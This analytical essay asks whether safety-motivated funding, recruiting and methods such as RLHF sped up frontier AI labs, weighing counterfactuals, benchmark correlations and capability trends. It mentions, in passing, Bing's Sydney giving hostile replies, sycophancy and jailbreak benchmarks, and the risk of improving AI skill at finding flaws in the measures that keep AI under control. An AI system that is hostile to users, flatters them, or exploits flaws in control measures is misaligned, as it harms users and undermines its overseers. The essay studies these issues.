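Counting where a programme's graduates work doesn't show whether the programme sped up those labs, because some graduates would have joined the same labs without it, and because an employer's name doesn't show whether a graduate works on safety. A programme could learn more by comparing applicants just above and just below its cut-off, as Howell did, and asking both groups a few years later where they work and on what. If 30% of those it only just accepted and 20% of those it only just rejected were doing capabilities research, the programme would have added about ten capabilities researchers for every 100 people it accepted near the cut-off.

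### From safety organisations to labs

Some people have moved directly from safety funders to labs. Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy from 2019 until 2025, when he left to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He thought he was unusually well suited to the work and would learn a lot from seeing a lab up close.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, even counting its part in accelerating AI, but he was less sure than he would have liked. He also said he might work at a harmful company if his own work there did good. In the formula, his w′ was close to zero because his work at Open Philanthropy didn't make AI more capable. His effect on Anthropic's speed depends on whether a better character makes Claude a better product, and on who would otherwise have designed that character.

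He also accepted that Anthropic may be taking too much of the safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, but he decided to join anyway. The organisations that people leave lose that talent, and a calculation based only on the lab's gains leaves out this loss.

Others have gone to companies that don't present themselves as safety projects. In 2025 three people from Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work across the economy. Epoch's funders sped up Mechanize's work only if the founders would otherwise have done something else, or would have struggled to raise money without the reputation they earned at Epoch. Outsiders can't easily establish either condition.

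### Who answers for the labs?

In a 2026 online exchange about programmes that recruit and train people to work on catastrophic risks, one participant said that such work had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participant argued that anyone who counts those companies among its effects should conclude that the work has probably done much more harm than good so far.

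Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. These include a public record of having worried about AI for a long time, and a community that people turn to when they want to understand it. Another participant agreed, and thought that a world without the movement would face the same risks with less understanding of them. That participant also expected future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones did, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons.

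Habryka's rule uses the same baseline for harm and benefit, which is fair. It helps judge whether the movement did more good than harm, but it doesn't make the speed-up any smaller. The prediction about future programmes is plausible for ordinary recruits, since skills that were rare in 2019 were much easier to find by 2022. It is less plausible for the few who go on to found companies or lead research, as Amodei did.

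Habryka thought some such programmes were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. As a rough rule, he said the bad ones mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

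## Did safety research produce methods that made AI more capable?

Safety researchers can speed up labs they never join, because anyone can copy a published method. Critics most often cite RLHF as an example. It was developed at OpenAI and DeepMind by researchers who worried about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

A method can speed up AI by making models more capable, so that they solve problems they couldn't before. It can also make a product saleable, which brings in money for larger models, or make developers willing to release a system they would otherwise have held back. Each effect requires different evidence, and people arguing about RLHF often confuse them.

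### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries to earn as much reward as possible. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's judgements to learn the reward instead:

1. The program attempts the task, and the researchers record its attempts.
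2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The first program practises to earn the highest reward that the reward model predicts. Its new attempts supply new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

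P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, P is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

Because the reward model replaced human feedback most of the time, people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers had a safety motive, since a program may satisfy a badly written reward formula without doing what people want. But they also wrote that solving this problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". So they expected from the start that the method would make AI more useful.

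### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that he had hoped to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models by mid-2018, but an early prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first such project in 2019. The team also had to build software for working with large language models, and that software could have helped OpenAI even if RLHF had failed. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team refined RLHF by having people compare summaries of a text, until the method seemed ready for products.

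*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests like those its customers sent, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

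Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the InstructGPT model also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

This shows that people found the small model more useful, but not that it was more capable. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often failed to do what people asked. When OpenAI asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story. OpenAI picked this example to make a point, but the example shows how a model can lose such a comparison without lacking ability.

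Other tests support this reading. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, but RLHF by itself lowered scores on several tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a test in which models had to follow feedback and remove offensive words from a sentence. The full-size GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, the full-size InstructGPT 35.6%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT 2.5%. This is one narrow task, but the result suggests that RLHF mostly drew out abilities the models already had.

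The commercial effect was much larger. A model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters is far cheaper to run, and the RLHF training for the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at least, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models, which a company with no interest in safety could also have concluded.

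### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

In his retrospective, Christiano argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF as it became more valuable. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

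Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He said no other lab focused on capability had set up RLHF in the year and a half since GPT-3, except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

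Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, and that ChatGPT was easy for anyone to use. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that people would probably have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out, less than four months after ChatGPT.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, its share is four to eight weeks. Both men were guessing, but they disagreed far less than their argument made it seem.

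Christiano also conceded that the best argument that safety-minded people did harm rests on their part in training language models, not on RLHF. He had worked on both, so the concession was not self-serving. It also fits the evidence that Dario Amodei's team sped up the scaling of these models.

### Who else could have done it?

Preference learning predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of work going back to 2011, and say their basic approach follows that of a group led by Akrour, which had tried it on much simpler problems. The main contribution of the 2017 paper was to make it work with large neural networks. Ouyang and colleagues also list researchers who used human feedback to train systems for translation, dialogue and story-writing from 2016 onwards. Somebody would very likely have tried preference learning on large language models eventually.

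But Christiano also recalled that, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with such expensive judgements. Safety researchers were the first to prove them wrong. According to Habryka, people working on RLHF used to say that the work might well not happen without them, though he admitted that he might be misremembering what Christiano himself had said. If Habryka's recollection is right, those earlier statements deserve more weight than a defence written after ChatGPT.

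Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano's work. Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too. Schulman is a plausible substitute if the baseline removes only Christiano's project, but he might have worked on something else if the safety movement had never arisen.

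#### Imitation instead of RLHF

OpenAI's own results cast some doubt on the claim that imitation works nearly as well. The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size given only supervised fine-tuning, though the supervised model was still much better than GPT-3.

Other researchers were already working on supervised fine-tuning. Two projects, FLAN and T0, had trained models to follow instructions using public datasets, without RLHF. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on those datasets almost four times out of five. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which contained few of the open-ended writing tasks that customers wanted. Any company with customers could have collected examples of those tasks.

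Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies soon after its release in February 2023. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka relied on that guess and took Sydney's behaviour as evidence that imitation couldn't produce a viable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so it is weak evidence for either side.

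Another participant guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, comparing typical answers understates RLHF's effect on developers' willingness to release a product.

#### Chatbots that other labs had not released

By early 2022 Google had built a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, without RLHF, but had not released it to the general public. It is less clear why Google held it back. Google may have worried about offensive answers, which RLHF could have reduced, or about its reputation and its search business.

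DeepMind and Anthropic trained chatbots with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but this is poor evidence that the method would have spread without the safety movement, because Irving helped lead DeepMind's project after leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. Character.AI, a startup whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, is a better comparison. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that people were impressed with it and that it seemed to rely mainly on prompts and on imitating dialogue, though it might also have used RLHF.

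A reasonable guess is that, without safety researchers, companies would have started using RLHF on large language models one to three years later. A popular chatbot would probably have come only a few months to a year later, because the underlying models were improving anyway and developers could have trained them to imitate example answers in the meantime. That chatbot would have given more offensive answers, and some companies might have waited longer to release one.

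### Interpretability, AI feedback and evaluations

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for cases where work on a safety goal also makes models more capable in general. One of its examples is training models on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models. The paper advises researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship at the time, so safety-motivated money was also paying for work on how to avoid such side effects.

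Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could speed up AI through all three routes. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that developers who understand their models better will build new ones faster, and that advances in safety "almost always shorten AI timelines". The mechanism is plausible, but an explanation of what a model is doing may not suggest a better way to train one. Showing a speed-up would require a case where a lab changed its training because of interpretability research and got better results than it otherwise would have.

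AI feedback replaces the human judge in RLHF with another model. This cuts the cost of each judgement, so any company that uses RLHF has a commercial reason to try it. It may help less with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can reward correct ones directly.

Evaluations can speed up AI by giving developers a target. For example, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but developers now use it to show how capable their models are. Still, companies and universities produce many difficult tests, so the absence of any one would probably have made little difference.

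### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. The researchers gave a range of language models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method to combine each model's results into one capability score. For the chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means both measures rank the models in the same order, and −100% means the order is reversed.

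| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
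| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two of the capability tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

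The correlations suggest that greater capability raises many safety scores. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable, but they do show where spillovers are likely, since a researcher trying to raise a model's TruthfulQA score may find that the easiest way is to make the model more knowledgeable.

Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Safety-motivated money could then pay for capability research directly. The effect on the pace of AI depends on whether those researchers could have found the money elsewhere, and people doing ordinary capability research can usually apply to other funders.

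*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that funders use the measure as a rule, supporting only projects whose correlation with capability is below a set limit. This rule would be hard to apply, as RLHF shows. RLHF aims to produce answers that people prefer, and benchmarks that measure this preference correlate strongly with capability, so a fund might reject it. But if the fund had tested GPT-3 before and after RLHF, it would have seen some capability scores fall and might have approved the project, missing the commercial effect.

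### Does safety work still feed capability?

More recent work has clarified the arguments but not settled them. In *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, argues that alignment methods can make a developer more competitive. That would support critics who think safety research speeds up AI, but the company has a reason to stress such examples because it is trying to persuade investors and policymakers that safety is good for business.

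In 2026 people on LessWrong debated whether to make AI systems better at safety research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes the idea, partly because safety research and ordinary AI research may have the same bottlenecks. For example, models reason poorly about messy questions with no answer key. A technique that fixed this for safety researchers might also help labs design better models.

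A researcher who works on such projects replied that training a model on one kind of task usually doesn't make it much better at others. Someone could teach a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, without improving its other skills. The researcher accepted that there are exceptions, such as training models to follow instructions, which matters here because InstructGPT was trained that way. The researcher also said that companies already work so hard on AI's ability to do AI research that outsiders can add little. By this argument, the greater danger is in improving skills that companies aren't trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the measures that keep an AI system under control.

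That reply is more convincing for 2026 than for 2017. When few people were training language models to follow instructions, a small safety team could make a noticeable difference. An equally good idea now competes with the work of thousands of people and systems looking for the same improvement.

Safety research can also slow a lab down by using computing power that the lab needs for other work. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development and customers. The paper models a lab that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If this lab doubled the computing for safety research by taking it from capability research, capability research would lose a tenth of its computing. The change would speed up the lab only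 if an hour of computing advanced capability more when used for safety research than when used for capability research. That is unlikely for most projects, though RLHF may have come close if progress is measured by revenue as well as test scores.

This loss occurs only when safety work displaces capability work. If a donor pays for safety research at a university, the labs keep all their computing power and can still use any method the university publishes.

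The effect of safety methods on developers' willingness to proceed is the hardest to measure. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that, without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety measures and slow down while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. A more dangerous lab could then take the lead even if no lab sped up. But a new safety method can also lead a cautious lab to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, which speeds up competition. Records of why labs delayed or approved particular releases would help show which effect is larger.

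### What industry would have paid for

The table applies the investment test to each kind of research.

| Work | Would industry have paid? | How much difference did safety-motivated support probably make? |
|---|---|---|
| First RLHF experiments, 2017–2019 | Perhaps, but later | Brought the method forward, possibly by years |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes, since OpenAI had paying customers | Little by then |
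| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, other groups were already doing it | Very little |
| AI feedback | Yes, once RLHF was in use, to save on labour | Little, beyond an earlier start |
| Difficult general benchmarks | Yes | Very little |
| Exploratory interpretability and safety theory | Often not | Potentially a lot |

InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning, AI feedback and general benchmarks mostly fail the additionality test, so their funders can reasonably argue that they did little to speed up AI. But the same baseline has to apply to harms and benefits, as it does for grants, so those funders also can't claim much credit for the safety benefits. If OpenAI would have trained InstructGPT anyway to please its customers, those customers would have got more truthful answers without safety-motivated funding.

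A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected to Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF regardless, his work on it can't have done much good. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is true of harm as well as good. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, they deserve credit for giving people two more years to study its weaknesses, but they are also responsible for however much two years of more saleable models sped up AI. They are not responsible for all the good and harm RLHF has done since.

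Companies have less reason to fund exploratory safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms probably do too little of it, since they pay the full cost upfront while their competitors share the benefits. A donor who funds such research is therefore more likely to be paying for work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. If the research later helps someone build a more capable model, it is harder for the donor to argue that industry would have funded it anyway.

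## By how many months could the frontier have moved?

Most of the estimates so far apply to one lab or one method. If another lab was close behind, a delay would have set the frontier back by fewer months than it set back that lab or method. A head start gained in 2018 may also have shrunk since.

### Three inputs

A simple estimate of the effect on the frontier is

time shift = p × M × k

Here p is the chance that the result depended on the support, M is the number of months until another group would have reached it, and k is the share of the lead that lasted. The inputs in the table are illustrative.

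| Case | p | M | k | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.3 months |
| Low, but with the high value of k | 0.05 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 months |
| Low, but with the high value of M | 0.05 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.6 months |
| Low, but with the high value of p | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| High | 0.5 | 24 | 0.8 | 9.6 months |

The high case is 32 times the low case. Moving p from its low to its high value multiplies the result by 10, while doing the same for M and k multiplies it by only 2 and 1.6. A funder and a critic who agreed on p would therefore have settled most of their dispute. But because p depends on offers that nobody made, it also has the least evidence behind it.

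The result is an average. In the high case, there is a 50% chance that the support made no difference and a 50% chance that it brought the frontier forward by 19.2 months.

The formula suits support without which a lab would never have got a result. If the lab would have got the result later anyway, the length of that delay should replace M whenever it is shorter than M. For Open Philanthropy's grant, the delay was one to three months. Microsoft invested before OpenAI trained GPT-3, so there may be only a one-in-three chance that a shortage of money in 2018 would still have delayed GPT-3 in 2020. With that chance, a two-month delay and a k of 0.5, the time shift is about ten days.

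### How far behind were the other labs?

The gap between a leading system and the next comparable one is a natural first guess at M.

| Leading system | Comparable system from another group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | About 2 years |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup Zhipu, August 2022 | 27 months |
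| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | 11–12 months |
| Best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | About 2 months of progress |

These gaps can be too short or too long. DeepMind had read the GPT-3 paper before it finished Gopher, and Rethink Priorities judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up similar models elsewhere than any other factor, including sponsored computing and free software. Without GPT-3 to learn from, DeepMind would probably have needed longer than seven months, so the observed gap understates M. But labs also keep finished models to themselves. DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, so publication dates would give a gap of 19 months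 instead of seven.

The estimate also depends on which capability is chosen. Google and Anthropic could release competitors to ChatGPT within four months because each already had a working chatbot. Nobody else had a model as strong as GPT-4 ready, and Google and Anthropic took about a year to match it.

The figure for 2026 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October, while Gemini 4 Argon had 166. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier had gained 19 points in 14 months, or about 1.4 a month. At that rate, the three-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the two leaders equals roughly two months of progress.

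A gap that small is close to the limit of what the index can measure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 instead of 169. Lee also found that Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. Different labs may therefore be at the frontier for different skills.

Models that anyone can download are further behind. Mantell and Stewart put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. Its Chinese developer also helped build GLM-130B, which appeared 27 months after GPT-3. The two comparisons use different tests, but the drop from 27 months to six or seven is large enough to suggest that followers now catch up much faster.

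If M is now about two months, support for a leading lab could directly bring the frontier forward by only about two months, even if the lab would certainly have failed without it. The same support could have had a much larger effect in 2019, when few groups were trying to build very large language models.

### Labs that react to one another

Labs have often reacted to one another. OpenAI's founders started their lab partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and ChatGPT drew a surge of investment into the whole industry. The formula so far leaves out such effects, and so does the argument that a lab would have found the money elsewhere.

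In a chain like this, an early contribution could matter far more than its size suggests. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Google would never have bought DeepMind without the founders' introduction to Peter Thiel at MIRI's conference, and a 50% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without that purchase. Then there is a 20% chance that OpenAI would not exist without the introduction. That could be true even if other investors could have replaced every pound that safety-minded investors put into DeepMind.

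These percentages are invented, and longer causal chains are weaker because something else could have prompted each step. Google had already bought the Toronto researchers' company, for example, so Elon Musk might have wanted a counterweight to Google even if DeepMind had never existed.

The effect of a provocation depends on what rivals would have done without it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a game between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this game, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has to be provoked into it, and one more competitor changes little.

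Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. This could happen if a side that raced alone got only 2.5. Each side would then do better to hold back as long as the other did, but a single defector could start a race. Google's behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. It kept its chatbot LaMDA from the general public until ChatGPT came out, then released Bard within four months.

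#### Did Anthropic hurry OpenAI?

In a 2023 online exchange, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. The critic thought pressure from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier, and that almost no other lab was good enough to exert such pressure. The critic also expected the effect to grow, since earlier releases attract money, chips and talent sooner.

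The person who replied, who had recommended supporting a careful AI lab, doubted that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI equally early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would have continued its research, and the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and image generators were attracting investors too. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which might have delayed regulation.

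The reply is convincing about research in the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, but less so about the investment that followed. Its author accepted that investment probably depends partly on how capable AI visibly is and partly on how long investors have had to react. If each accounts for half, releasing a chatbot four months early brings later investment forward by about two months. That is within the range of guesses about ChatGPT's effect, which run from Paul Christiano's one to four weeks to Oliver Habryka's eight to 16 weeks. The author also said they had been more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. That supports the critic, because the largest safety-motivated investments in Anthropic came in 2021 and 2022.

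Even the critic's figure of three to five months can't simply be attributed to Anthropic's investors, since venture capitalists might have funded the same company. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, without safety-motivated money, Anthropic would have been too weak to worry OpenAI in 2022. The investors' expected effect is then 20% of three to five months, or about three to four weeks. Without the safety movement, Anthropic would probably not have existed in anything like its present form, so nearly all of the three to five months would count as the movement's effect.

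At first, FTX's investment probably mattered mainly through such reactions. OpenAI was ahead in 2022 and 2023, so speeding up Anthropic did not directly advance the frontier until Anthropic caught up in 2024.

Competition for customers may since have become a larger effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. More revenue pays for more computing. But some of Anthropic's customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google instead, so displacement applies to sales as well as investments.

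### Catching up from a later start

A lab that starts late can buy better chips and copy better methods. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million in computing, and that Meta's run for a similar model two years later cost $1.7 million. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and training methods published by then could have cut the computing needed by another two-thirds. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is still falling, faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

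Suppose, for example, that spending on AI doubles every six months and the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Computing then doubles about 2.67 times a year. If spending starts 12 months late but chips improve on schedule, computing is two doublings behind, which takes nine months to make up, so k is 0.75. If investors also notice how much better the chips have become and skip the first doubling in spending, the delay falls to 4.5 months and k to about 0.38.

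Remmelt Ellen argued that demand from AI companies helps improve chips. If so, a late starter would also have worse chips at any given date, and k would be closer to 1.

#### A world without the safety movement

David Manheim, who researches AI risk, imagined how AI might have developed after a late start. In his story, nobody worries about advanced AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models as dull business software, which spreads through help desks and purchasing departments in 2025. Nobody rushes to make the models much larger, because nobody is trying to build general intelligence.

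Eventually the companies notice that larger models are worth building. They spend billions of dollars on 2027 chips instead of 2024 chips, and by the start of 2027 they have what Manheim calls GPT-6-level models. AI stays years behind its real history for most of the story but nearly catches up by the end. It is more dangerous, because progress comes suddenly and few people have worked on safety.

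Manheim writes that "none of this is evidence", but his story shows what would have to be true for k to fall almost to zero. One requirement is that advanced chips must be plentiful despite years of weaker demand. In the story, European regulators make this possible by pushing ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, to license its technology to several companies. Without that invented event, his late starters might have had plenty of money but too few chips.

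The size of the speedup also depends on when it is measured. By his account, the safety movement had brought AI forward by years as of 2023 but by only months as of 2027, so a critic and a defender of the movement could both be right if they had different years in mind.

The same adjustment applies to the people behind GPT-3. Safety-motivated researchers may have brought something like GPT-3 forward by six to 18 months, less than Ryan Greenblatt's top figure of three years. If 38% to 75% of that lead has lasted, the frontier is now two to 14 months ahead of where it would have been. The lower half of that range seems more likely, since a late starter would have had six years to benefit from better chips and methods.

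### Could trend data settle it?

Measuring the shift would be better than multiplying guesses. Economists have two standard methods for judging the effect of a single event.

An interrupted time series fits a trend to the years before the event, extends it, and compares it with what happened afterwards. For an index of AI capability Y at time t, and support that began at time t₀, the equation is

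Y = a + bt + cD + e(t − t₀)D + noise

D is 0 before the support and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c measures a one-time jump in the index, and e measures a lasting change in its pace. Dividing c by b, the index's yearly rise before the support, converts the jump into time. If the index was rising by 16 points a year and jumped by 4, AI is three months ahead of its earlier trend.

The other method is the synthetic control, which Thales West's team used to study protected forests. To estimate the effect of donations to OpenAI, one might combine Google Brain and the Facebook and Baidu labs into a composite that resembled OpenAI before the donations, then measure how far OpenAI moved ahead of it afterward.

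An interrupted time series fails here because the record starts too late. The index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) begins in March 2022, after Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei's team had built GPT-3. If those events moved the whole curve earlier by a fixed amount, whether three days or three years, they shifted every point in the data equally and left no break in the trend.

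A synthetic control fails because the labs affect each other. Suppose safety-motivated support brings OpenAI's next model forward by six months, and OpenAI's results then bring Google's forward by four. OpenAI has gained only two months relative to Google, although the frontier has moved by six. Selection leads to overestimates, as in studies of development finance, because funders backed teams that already looked promising. There is also no world without the funding to compare the whole frontier against.

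#### How large a shift would be visible?

A new burst of support could in principle show up in current data if its effect were large enough. The most useful series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

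| Time shift | How much longer the time horizon would be |
|---|---|
| 0.3 months | 5% |
| 1 month | 18% |
| 6 months | 2.7 times as long |
| 9.6 months | 4.8 times as long |

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake and lowered the estimate to about 12. The difference equals 35 days of progress, more than three times the low case. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to tell how good the model was or whether progress had sped up.

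Uncertainty about the trend is a larger problem. Extending the trend two years ahead gives 4.6 doublings at the slow end of the confidence interval and 7 at the fast end, a difference of about ten months of progress. Even if METR measured every model perfectly, a shift would have to be about five months in either direction to fall outside that range.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gives a similar result over a shorter period. Based on eight models, it was rising by 13.6 points a year when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was one point above the trend, or about a month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, which observers took seriously as a sign of faster progress.

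Even a visible break in the trend wouldn't show what caused it. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But companies began using more computing to run their models at about the same time as they began using more reinforcement learning to train them, so Epoch AI couldn't separate the effects of these changes. Since trend data can't distinguish between technical changes that every lab made in 2024, it is unlikely to isolate one donor's influence.

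### When AI does the research

AI now does much of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. If better models speed up research, a small early lead might grow, and the low case would then understate the effect of early support.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)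 notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

If the pace of research depends only on how good the current models are, a world that starts six months behind stays six months behind, even as progress speeds up. It goes through the same stages at the same speeds as a world without the delay, only later. The gap in capability between the two worlds still grows, because each month contains more progress than the last.

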